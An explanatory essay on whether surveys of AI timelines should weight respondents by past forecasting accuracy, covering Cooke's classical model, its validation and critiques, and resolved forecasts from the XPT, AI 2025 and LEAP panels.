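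Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a panel on how invasive species that arrived by ship had affected the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, before the official figures came out. They also answered 41 questions that no data could settle, such as what the fish catch would be in 2025 and what it would have been without the invasive species.

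All nine experts were established specialists, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million. Two of them received all the weight, one 65% and the other 35%. On the test questions, the performance-weighted forecast scored 0.93 for accuracy and the equally weighted forecast scored 0.04. On the questions of interest, the two methods gave similar middle estimates, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

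### How well the weights have worked

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) looked at 516 experts from 49 studies and found that only 133 had an accuracy score above 0.05. If AI researchers are similar, an equally weighted survey gives about three-quarters of the weight to people whose stated probabilities would fail a basic accuracy test.

The most favorable evidence for performance weighting comes from in-sample tests, which score the pooled forecast on the same questions that set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies, though the count varies slightly with the version of the weights. In Cooke's larger collection, it beat equal weighting in 53 of 58. These results are weak evidence of how well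 the method does on new questions, because it picks its weights and cutoff using the answers.

Out-of-sample tests are fairer. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and scored the pooled forecast on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing eight to set the weights. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do better in at least that many about once in a thousand times. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weighting did better in 42.

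However, performance weighting won these contests because it was more informative, even though its calibration was slightly worse. Across the 49 studies, the average accuracy score on new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. In the earlier 33 studies, performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which by Cooke's rule of thumb means ranges about half as wide. Since the contest multiplies the two scores, the gain in information more than made up for the loss in accuracy. This trade-off suits someone who finds the equally weighted range too wide to use, but it is less attractive to a reader of an AI survey who mainly wants events given a 10% chance to happen 10% of the time.

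The model doesn't score experts on how close their middle estimates are to the truth, so the accuracy of those estimates is a more independent test of the weighting. Cooke and colleagues report that the performance-weighted forecast's middle estimate was "58% closer" to the truth than a simple average of the experts' middle estimates. They mean that the simple average's error was 1.58 times as large, so weighting cut the error by a little over a third.

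Part of that gain comes from averaging the experts' whole distributions rather than from the weights. With equal weights, the middle of the averaged distribution was already 29% closer by the same measure. Compared with that, performance weights cut the error by only about 18% (1 − 1.29 ÷ 1.58). This is the relevant comparison for the ESPAI, which already averages whole distributions. The figures also seem to come from the questions that set the weights, so the improvement on new questions is probably smaller. Colson and Cooke do cite some out-of-sample support from an earlier analysis of 75 million test predictions, many of them overlapping, in which the performance-weighted middle estimate was the closer one 74% of the time.

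Cooke and his collaborators did much of this validation, although they also published data that others have used. Separately, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the model to eight groups of experts who had forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef. This test was also in-sample. Median accuracy scores were no better with performance weights than with equal weights, but most versions of the performance weights gave more informative forecasts. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that other studies may see none.

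### Clemen's two questions

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly and how well it works out of sample.

When there are few questions, an expert can sometimes raise her accuracy score by answering dishonestly. Suppose her ten intervals would all contain the true answer, with five answers on each side of her middle values. Her score would be 0.55. If she deliberately placed one interval far too high and another far too low, one true answer would fall below its interval and one above, and the other eight could split evenly around her middle values. Her score would then rise to 0.83. Cooke's guarantee of honesty covers average probabilities over a long series of questions, not each answer in a series of ten. Few respondents would bother to cheat like this, but organizers who attach money or prestige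 to the scores should be aware that it's possible.

Cooke (2008) replied that the second question was the most important one Clemen had raised. Clemen had tested 14 studies by leaving out one test question at a time, using the others to set the weights, and scoring the forecast for the omitted question. Performance weighting won in nine of the studies, and if each win were a 50-50 chance, it would win at least nine about 21% of the time. Other researchers who repeated the exercise with more studies found a significant advantage for performance weighting across a set of 28, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

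Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke repeat his example. One expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both did equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert looks four times as good on the remaining nine tosses and gets 80% of the weight. The pooled chance of tails falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, and this forecast is then tested on the missing tail. The same happens in reverse when a head is left out, so the pooled forecast does badly on all ten tosses.

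The example shows that the test can exaggerate the harm, but some of the harm is real. Suppose the coin is fair and the weights come from nine tosses. One side must have come up more often by chance, so the pooled forecast will favor it by at least 68% to 32%. That is a worse forecast than 50%, even for a new toss.

Later tests avoided the problem by holding back several questions at once. Cooke split 13 large panels in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, it won more often than it lost whatever share of the questions they used to set the weights, but in a study on surgical procedures it lost at every split. The advantage was largest where the best expert had a high accuracy score, and was almost unrelated to the number of test questions.

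These results answer much of Clemen's criticism, but they only show that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others. The method is meant to improve forecasts that nobody can check yet. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later learned the answers to the questions of interest in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. For AI timelines, going from test questions to the real question would require an unusually large extrapolation.

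### Why better weights can give worse forecasts

Suppose two forecasters have no systematic bias, and their errors are independent with variances of 1 and 2, so the first is better. If the first gets weight w, the variance of the pooled error is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 2

The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives the better forecaster two-thirds.

| Weight on the better forecaster | Variance of the pooled error |
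|---|---|
| 2/3 (the best weights) | 0.67 |
| 1/2 (equal weights) | 0.75 |
| 1/3 (the best weights the wrong way round) | 1.00 |

Using the best weights instead of equal ones lowers the variance by 0.08, but assigning them the wrong way round raises it by 0.25, about three times as much. An analyst therefore has to be right about who is more accurate more than 75% of the time for unequal weights to lower the variance on average.

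In practice, the analyst doesn't know the variances and has to estimate them from test questions. Suppose she weights each forecaster in inverse proportion to the average squared error on those questions, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The expected variance of the pooled error then depends on how many questions she has:

| Test questions per forecaster | Expected variance |
|---|---|
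| 4 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.70 |

With four questions, she would do better to ignore the results and weight the two forecasters equally, even though one is better. With about seven, weighting by the results does as well as weighting equally. Four is also the number of narrow tasks that each ESPAI respondent estimates dates for.

Estimation errors like these are a leading explanation of the forecast combination puzzle. Simple averages of economic forecasts are often at least as accurate as averages with carefully estimated weights, although the weights should help in theory. The problem gets worse when the forecasters are equally good, because weighting them then has no benefit to offset the errors. In a large panel of equally skilled people with independent errors, inverse-error weights estimated from ten questions would raise the variance of the pooled error by about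 a third.

Cooke and colleagues argue that equal weighting assumes all differences between experts are noise, and they have strong evidence that the differences are real. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create artificial experts with no lasting skill. The real panel's average accuracy score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the experts' differences were only luck.

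But equal weighting doesn't depend on that assumption. In the example, one forecaster's error variance is twice the other's, and equal weights still do better with only four test questions. To justify performance weights, differences in accuracy have to be large compared with the noise in measuring them. They often were in Cooke's panels, where the best and worst accuracy scores typically differed by a factor of at least 10,000. This may be why performance weights did better there than in economic forecasting. Hanea and Nane suggest another reason, which is that equal weights often do well for middle estimates, while performance weights help more in describing uncertainty.

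Forecasters' errors are also rarely independent, because AI researchers, like the safety leaders, tend to read the same things. If every forecaster has an error variance of 1 and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of an equally weighted average of N people is

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ N

This is 0.55 for ten people and 0.5005 for a thousand. No weights within such a group can bring it below 0.5, because half of the variance comes from a mistake everyone shares. To get below that, the organizers would have to add people who make different mistakes, such as economists or forecasters from outside AI.

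Correlation also complicates the choice of weights between two people. In the example with variances of 1 and 2, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better forecaster should get about 82% of the weight instead of 67%. Above a correlation of about 0.71, the other forecaster's best weight is negative. An analyst would have to estimate these correlations too, and small mistakes can change the weights a lot. The classical model doesn't need these estimates because it scores each expert separately, but its scores therefore can't show whether two highly weighted experts are repeating the same view.

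### Averaging a selected few

A compromise is to use test results only to select a group of respondents, and then to weight its members equally. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether one good forecaster deserves 40% more weight than another, and averaging still cancels some individual errors.

The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, chose its superforecasters in a similar way. Cooke writes in Resources magazine that the project started with more than 3,000 people and kept the top 2%, or about 60, which in effect gave everyone else a weight of zero.

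Dropping people can make the average less accurate, though. Suppose ten forecasters have independent errors, five with a variance of 1 and five with a larger variance, v. The average of all ten has a variance of (5 + 5v) ÷ 100, while the average of the best five has a variance of 0.2. Leaving out the weaker five helps only if v is above 3. If v is 2, the average of all ten is better.

Selecting respondents this way does less harm in a big survey, where hundreds of people remain, but the test may select people who were only lucky. If all 1,714 people who forecast HLMI in 2023 had guessed at four yes-or-no questions, about 107 would have got all four right. With ten questions, one or two would. A group chosen with too few questions would do well on the test but then forecast no better than everyone else.

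A selected group is at least safer than relying on one person. The classical model, with its cutoff chosen to maximize its score and the same weights on every question, gave all the weight to a single expert in 15 of the 33 studies. If v is 4 and the analyst mistakes a weak forecaster for a strong one, the error variance is 4 when relying on that person alone and 0.32 when including them in a group of five.

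For years, Metaculus calculated a "Metaculus Prediction," which gave more weight to people whose past forecasts had been more accurate and adjusted the result for earlier biases. Its "Community Prediction" is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, regardless of who made them. By 2025, visitors normally saw the Community Prediction, so an AI date from Metaculus does not necessarily reflect the view of its most accurate members.

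### What an AI survey would need

Weighting respondents by accuracy first requires test questions similar enough to the real one that doing well on them is evidence of accuracy on it. Hanea and Nane sort test questions by subject and by whether the answer exists yet. The AI examples here are invented.

| | The answer doesn't exist yet | The answer exists, but respondents don't know it |
|---|---|---|
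| Same subject | How long a software task the best model can complete at year's end | Unpublished results of a new benchmark |
| Neighboring subject | Next quarter's sales of AI chips | Confidential figures on data centers' electricity use |

They consider the top left box the most desirable and the bottom right a last resort. For an online survey, the left column has another advantage, because respondents can't look up or leak an answer that doesn't exist. General knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict how an expert will do on questions in her own field.

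AI offers plenty of material for test questions. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would resolve within three to six months, whereas AI companies frequently release new models and benchmark results. LEAP's monthly surveys already include such questions. But even a question in the top left box covers only a small part of what HLMI would involve.

The questions should ask for a quantity on a fixed date, not for the date of an event. Suppose a perfectly calibrated respondent dates 40 milestones and gives each a 25% chance of arriving within three years. After three years, about ten have arrived, all earlier than her middle date, because the later ones have not happened yet. About two fall in her lowest interval and eight in the second. If the organizers score only the resolved questions, her score is about 0.002, the same as the overconfident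 expert B's. The ESPAI's questions about narrow tasks have this problem for respondents who gave years. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years are easier to score.

Probabilities for yes-or-no events need a different scoring method. The classical model has a version for them, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more questions. The usual alternative, which LEAP uses, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Cooke objects that someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same score whether heads comes up 50 times in 100 or every time. That is true, but if heads came up every time, someone who said 90% would score much better than someone who said 50%. Squared error is probably good enough for comparing respondents who answered the same questions.

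The second requirement is variety. The accuracy score assumes that the results of the questions are independent, but one breakthrough can push ten benchmarks above everyone's forecasts at once. If the ten results always moved together, a perfectly calibrated respondent would have a 5% chance that all ten landed above her 95% values, which would give her an accuracy score of less than one in a trillion. A better set would mix benchmarks with prices, chip supply, company hiring and robot sales, and spread the resolution dates over a year or more.

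The third requirement is respondents' time. Early guidance on the classical model recommended eight to ten test questions, but Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a typical one-day workshop. At three minutes each, 15 questions would take 45 minutes, three times as long as the entire ESPAI. Many researchers would quit, and those who stayed might differ from the rest in ways besides patience. Most classical model studies have fewer than twenty experts, whom analysts interview or bring together and train in stating probabilities. At least for measuring uncertainty, Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing questionnaires to a large group and hoping that enough people reply, which is roughly how the ESPAI works.

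A survey team could keep its large sample and pay a random 200 respondents to answer the test questions as well. It could then compare the HLMI dates given by the most accurate third with those given by the least accurate third. With about 67 people in each group, the team would have a good chance of noticing if one group's dates were typically twice as far away as the other's. If the dates are similar, the team can keep equal weights without worrying much about the choice.

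If the dates do differ, the team could use weights partway between equal weights and performance weights. Experts A and B get 50% each under equal weights, and 99.5% and 0.5% under the classical model, so weights halfway between would give A about 75% and B about 25%. Halfway is arbitrary, and the team should choose the mixture before it sees which dates the accurate respondents gave. It could move closer to the performance weights as more test questions resolve and the scores become more reliable.

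## How past forecasts of AI progress bear on weighting

Many questions about AI progress have now resolved, so a survey team can look for accurate forecasters without writing its own test questions. As with credentials, forecasters' track records matter for weighting only if more accurate forecasters give different dates for human-level AI than less accurate ones.

### Experts against superforecasters

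The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, even though they had four months and good incentives to persuade one another.

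By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
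| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, though neither group thought any of these results likely. But over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

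The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of it.

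Pooling forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an advantage more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which made these rules hard to beat. Still, a survey team could score a trend line alongside its respondents' forecasts and give extra weight only to people who beat it.

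### How much four questions can prove

A team might weight each group by the probability it gave to what happened. On MATH, the experts' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters' (21.4 ÷ 9.3). The ratios for the other three results are about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions were independent, the team would multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 would give the experts 98.5% of the weight. But the four results aren't independent, since they all depended on how fast language models improved. If together they are only as informative as one typical question, the odds fall to the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1, and the experts get 74%. The right weight is probably between these two figures, but four questions are too few to determine it more precisely.

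The choice of weights makes a limited difference. The pooled probabilities of the four results would have averaged about 17% with equal weights and 24.6% with all the weight on the experts. Either way, readers would have expected slower progress than occurred.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI 2025 survey drew a very different crowd. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and had 421 respondents after filtering. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025, with the outcomes Epoch AI reported:

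| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
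| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though one was too high. The revenue forecast had the largest error in money terms, even though few groups were more bullish about AI than the forecasters.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse, by a margin that could be chance. So the survey gives no reason to favor or discount people who expect HLMI soon. It also can't show much about real skeptics, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, and most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. Someone who expects it in 2080 might have scored much better or much worse.

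An accuracy score can easily reflect something other than skill. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and halfway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the new score already exceeded the median forecast made before the announcement. Weighting respondents by their accuracy on this question would mostly reward those who replied late.

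Some errors came from the survey's briefing. It gave 35% as the best Cybench score because the organizers didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%. Its revenue figure used OpenAI's sales from August, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so the outdated figure explains only a little of the shortfall.

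Even the outcomes were open to argument. One question asked whether OpenAI would rate a model as a high risk for helping people make biological and similar weapons. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unscored because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. The median forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 if the answer is yes, 0.09 if it is no, and no score if the question is left out.

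### LEAP's first results

LEAP asks new questions every month, so its members should build up longer records. In its survey of November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

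The forecasts did miss, but the question is a poor test of individual forecasters because it covers so few problems. A reader pointed out beneath the post that the score rested on 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time. Luck could therefore decide whether a forecaster who said 20% looks better than one who said 33%.

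The spring 2026 questions on METR's time horizon had a similar result. The groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed, so AI had made most of the progress expected for the year before some panelists had answered.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast inaccurately. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress. Weighting the public by past accuracy would therefore have changed its forecasts little.

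### Were company leaders right?

Todd, who is on the panel himself, compared the main groups in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. He estimated that what they predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months.

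The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a survey team reason to hesitate before weighting company leaders heavily. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, only one had come true. The four misses included predictions for 2025 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. This result is compatible with Todd's, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss if scored only against its deadline but a near miss if scored by the length of the delay. Neither is a systematic test, since the ledger collects the most prominent predictions and Todd's groups did not all answer the same questions.

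Bold forecasts by less famous people fail too. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist questions, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%.

Superforecasters haven't given the latest dates on every question. On LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks, their median date was two years earlier than the experts'.

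### The mathematics nobody saw coming

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Several groups had forecast when something like this would happen.

| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | AI could solve such a problem | 50% within 27 years (2050) |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | AI could solve such a problem | 50% by about 2054 |
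| 17 Metaculus users | AI solves one alone and a journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Leading forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

The 2023 figure comes from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and the Metaculus date comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). Less than two years before OpenAI's solution, the typical ESPAI respondent expected to wait about three decades, a forecast no closer than the previous year's. The Metaculus users may still prove nearly right about their own question, because journals take a long time to check a proof.

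LEAP's experts disagreed widely about the chance of a solution by 2040. A quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Even a team that had known to listen only to an expert at 81% would have thought a solution in 2026 unlikely. If the chance is the same in each of the 15 years through 2040, the median expert's 60% works out to 1 − 0.4^(1/15), or about 6% a year, and 81% works out to about 10% a year, which puts the odds against a solution in 2026 at about nine to one.

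Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human forecasters and AI forecasting systems both made the 5% forecast. He calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work well elsewhere keep giving dates that are too late, though he reports that some experts see no problem. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance still happen one time in twenty. The case against the forecasters therefore depends on how many of their misses go in the same direction, but those misses largely share one cause.

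### When weights help and when they can't

A weighted average of point forecasts can't be lower than the lowest forecast or higher than the highest. Write each forecast as the truth plus an error *b* that everyone shares and an error *eᵢ* of the person's own. Because the weights sum to one, the pooled error is

b + Σ wᵢeᵢ

The weights can shrink the second part but do not change *b*, no matter how large the panel is or how well the team has measured skill.

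FrontierMath offers a case where weights help. In 2025, LEAP asked what the best score would be by 2030. The public's median was 50%, the experts' was 75%, and Todd forecast 97%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, and a best score can't fall, so the three forecasts lie on both sides of the level AI had already reached. Equal weights give 74%. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give

0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.8 × 97 = 90%

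Giving Todd 80% of the weight cuts the shortfall from 20 percentage points to four, but nobody had good grounds for doing so in 2025. On the same benchmark, he forecast only 32% by the end of 2026. He describes that forecast as more bullish than those of most panelists, yet AI passed 32% in 2025.

Wereighting can't help with LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for the end of 2026, and Todd forecast 23%. Any weighted average of the two falls between them, but the correct answer was at least 33%. Todd later put the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Reaching the right answer requires including someone who gave a higher forecast. A panel of hundreds probably contains such a person, but the team has to identify them before the result comes out.

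The same limit applies to dates. If every respondent's curve is below 50% in 2040, the average curve is too, so the average curve can't reach 50% before the earliest individual curve does.

Todd says he forecast too little progress because of two mistakes, which others may well have made too. After progress sped up in 2024, he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When a score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost nothing. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. Telling all respondents about such mistakes would reduce the shared error, which no choice of weights can do.

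### From next year's benchmark to the end of human labor

The Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT to test whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run opinion. It correlated participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. Those estimates don't cover when AI will match human workers, but they are the nearest available evidence.

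A correlation near zero has a useful consequence. When a team replaces equal weights with unequal ones, the average date moves by

r × (SD of the weights ÷ mean weight) × SD of the dates

where *r* is the correlation between weight and date, and SD stands for standard deviation. Take weights that vary a lot, with an SD as large as their mean, and dates with an SD of 20 years. If *r* is 0.05, the average moves by one year. It would take a correlation of 0.5 to move it by ten.

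The true correlation may be larger than the measured one, because a score based on a few questions is a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 will show up as 0.2. More questions would help, but the next large batch from the XPT doesn't resolve until 2030, and some of those questions will provide little evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have done nine times as well by the ratio used above. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have done better by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.91, which is less than 1.1.

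Luck is hardest to rule out for people with a single bold view. Suppose 300 forecasters each toss a coin to decide whether AI will beat expectations, then answer ten questions accordingly. If progress is fast and all ten results come out high, about 150 of them will have a perfect record. If they had tossed a separate coin for each question, the chance that even one of them got all ten right would be only about one in four. A perfect record can therefore look like strong evidence of skill when it may reflect one lucky guess. The best protection is to include questions that a bullish forecaster would get wrong, such as SWE-bench scores and public concern in the AI 2025 survey, or the cost of green hydrogen.

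Accuracy on benchmark forecasts also tests only one of the two judgments behind a forecast of full automation, which are how fast AI will improve on benchmarks and how long it will then take before AI can do whole jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark results track progress toward HLMI. If two respondents both correctly expect a benchmark to be solved in 2027, but one thinks AI will be able to do every job three years later and the other thinks it will take thirty, they have the same accuracy score. Performance weights would therefore average 2030 and 2057 equally, just as equal weights would.

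Questions about work would test the second judgment, and the few results so far are mixed. According to Todd, most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. He also says that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. LEAP has asked about the share of large technology companies' new hires who have at most a year's experience, which was 7% in late 2025. That measure is more closely related to occupations than a programming test is, though employers cut junior hiring for many reasons.

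### The case for weighting anyway

Respondents still differ in accuracy. In the XPT, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. If a survey pooled the public with specialists at equal weight, the largest and least accurate group would determine the forecast date. On the eight-hour question in LEAP, the public's forecast was nine years later than the superforecasters'.

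Weighting respondents individually could also matter. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. Yet computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, so weighting by profession would have little effect. Weighting by each person's forecasting record could have more, if the record were good enough. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research showing that forecasting skill can last. Superforecasters in that research stayed accurate through several years of questions on geopolitics, where results are plentiful and don't all depend on one trend.

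The AI 2025 survey shows a hint of the same pattern. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI timelines for years, came third out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks at the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. But Epoch AI may have mentioned them because they did well, so these two results are weak evidence. A fairer test would list the experienced forecasters in advance and compare all of them with the rest.

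A panel like LEAP already collects the records needed to weight members by accuracy, and its organizers plan to find out what the most accurate members believe about other topics. Publishing an accuracy-weighted date beside the equally weighted one would take little extra work. If the two dates agreed, readers would know that the headline date doesn't depend on the less accurate members.

In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI and its median superforecaster gave 2047, both assuming that the panel votes before 2100 that AGI exists. Changing the weights on the two groups can therefore move the average of these dates by at most three years, which is small compared with the median expert's own middle range of 2039 to 2065.

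The weights would even move the AGI date in the wrong direction. Experts underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did on the XPT's AI questions, so a team that relied on that record would favor the experts. Weights of 98.5% and 1.5% move the average from 2048.5 to 2050, even though forecasters in that record had already expected AI progress too late.

When people answered matters more than which of these groups they belong to. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022, XPT superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. LEAP's superforecasters now give a date 13 years earlier, although the definitions and some of the people differ. LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Superforecasters, who had expected slower AI progress,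 raised their answers by 0.39 levels, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. Dropping year-old answers may therefore improve a survey more than reweighting respondents.

To correct a shared error, a team would have to shift the pooled date, and past misses are a poor guide to how far or in which direction. ESPAI respondents expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a Millennium-type problem, and it took less than two. Dividing the experts' 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor of about 17 would put AGI in late 2027. But forecasters expected faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred, so a correction based on that benchmark would move AGI later than 2050. Open Philanthropy (2023) also cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast.
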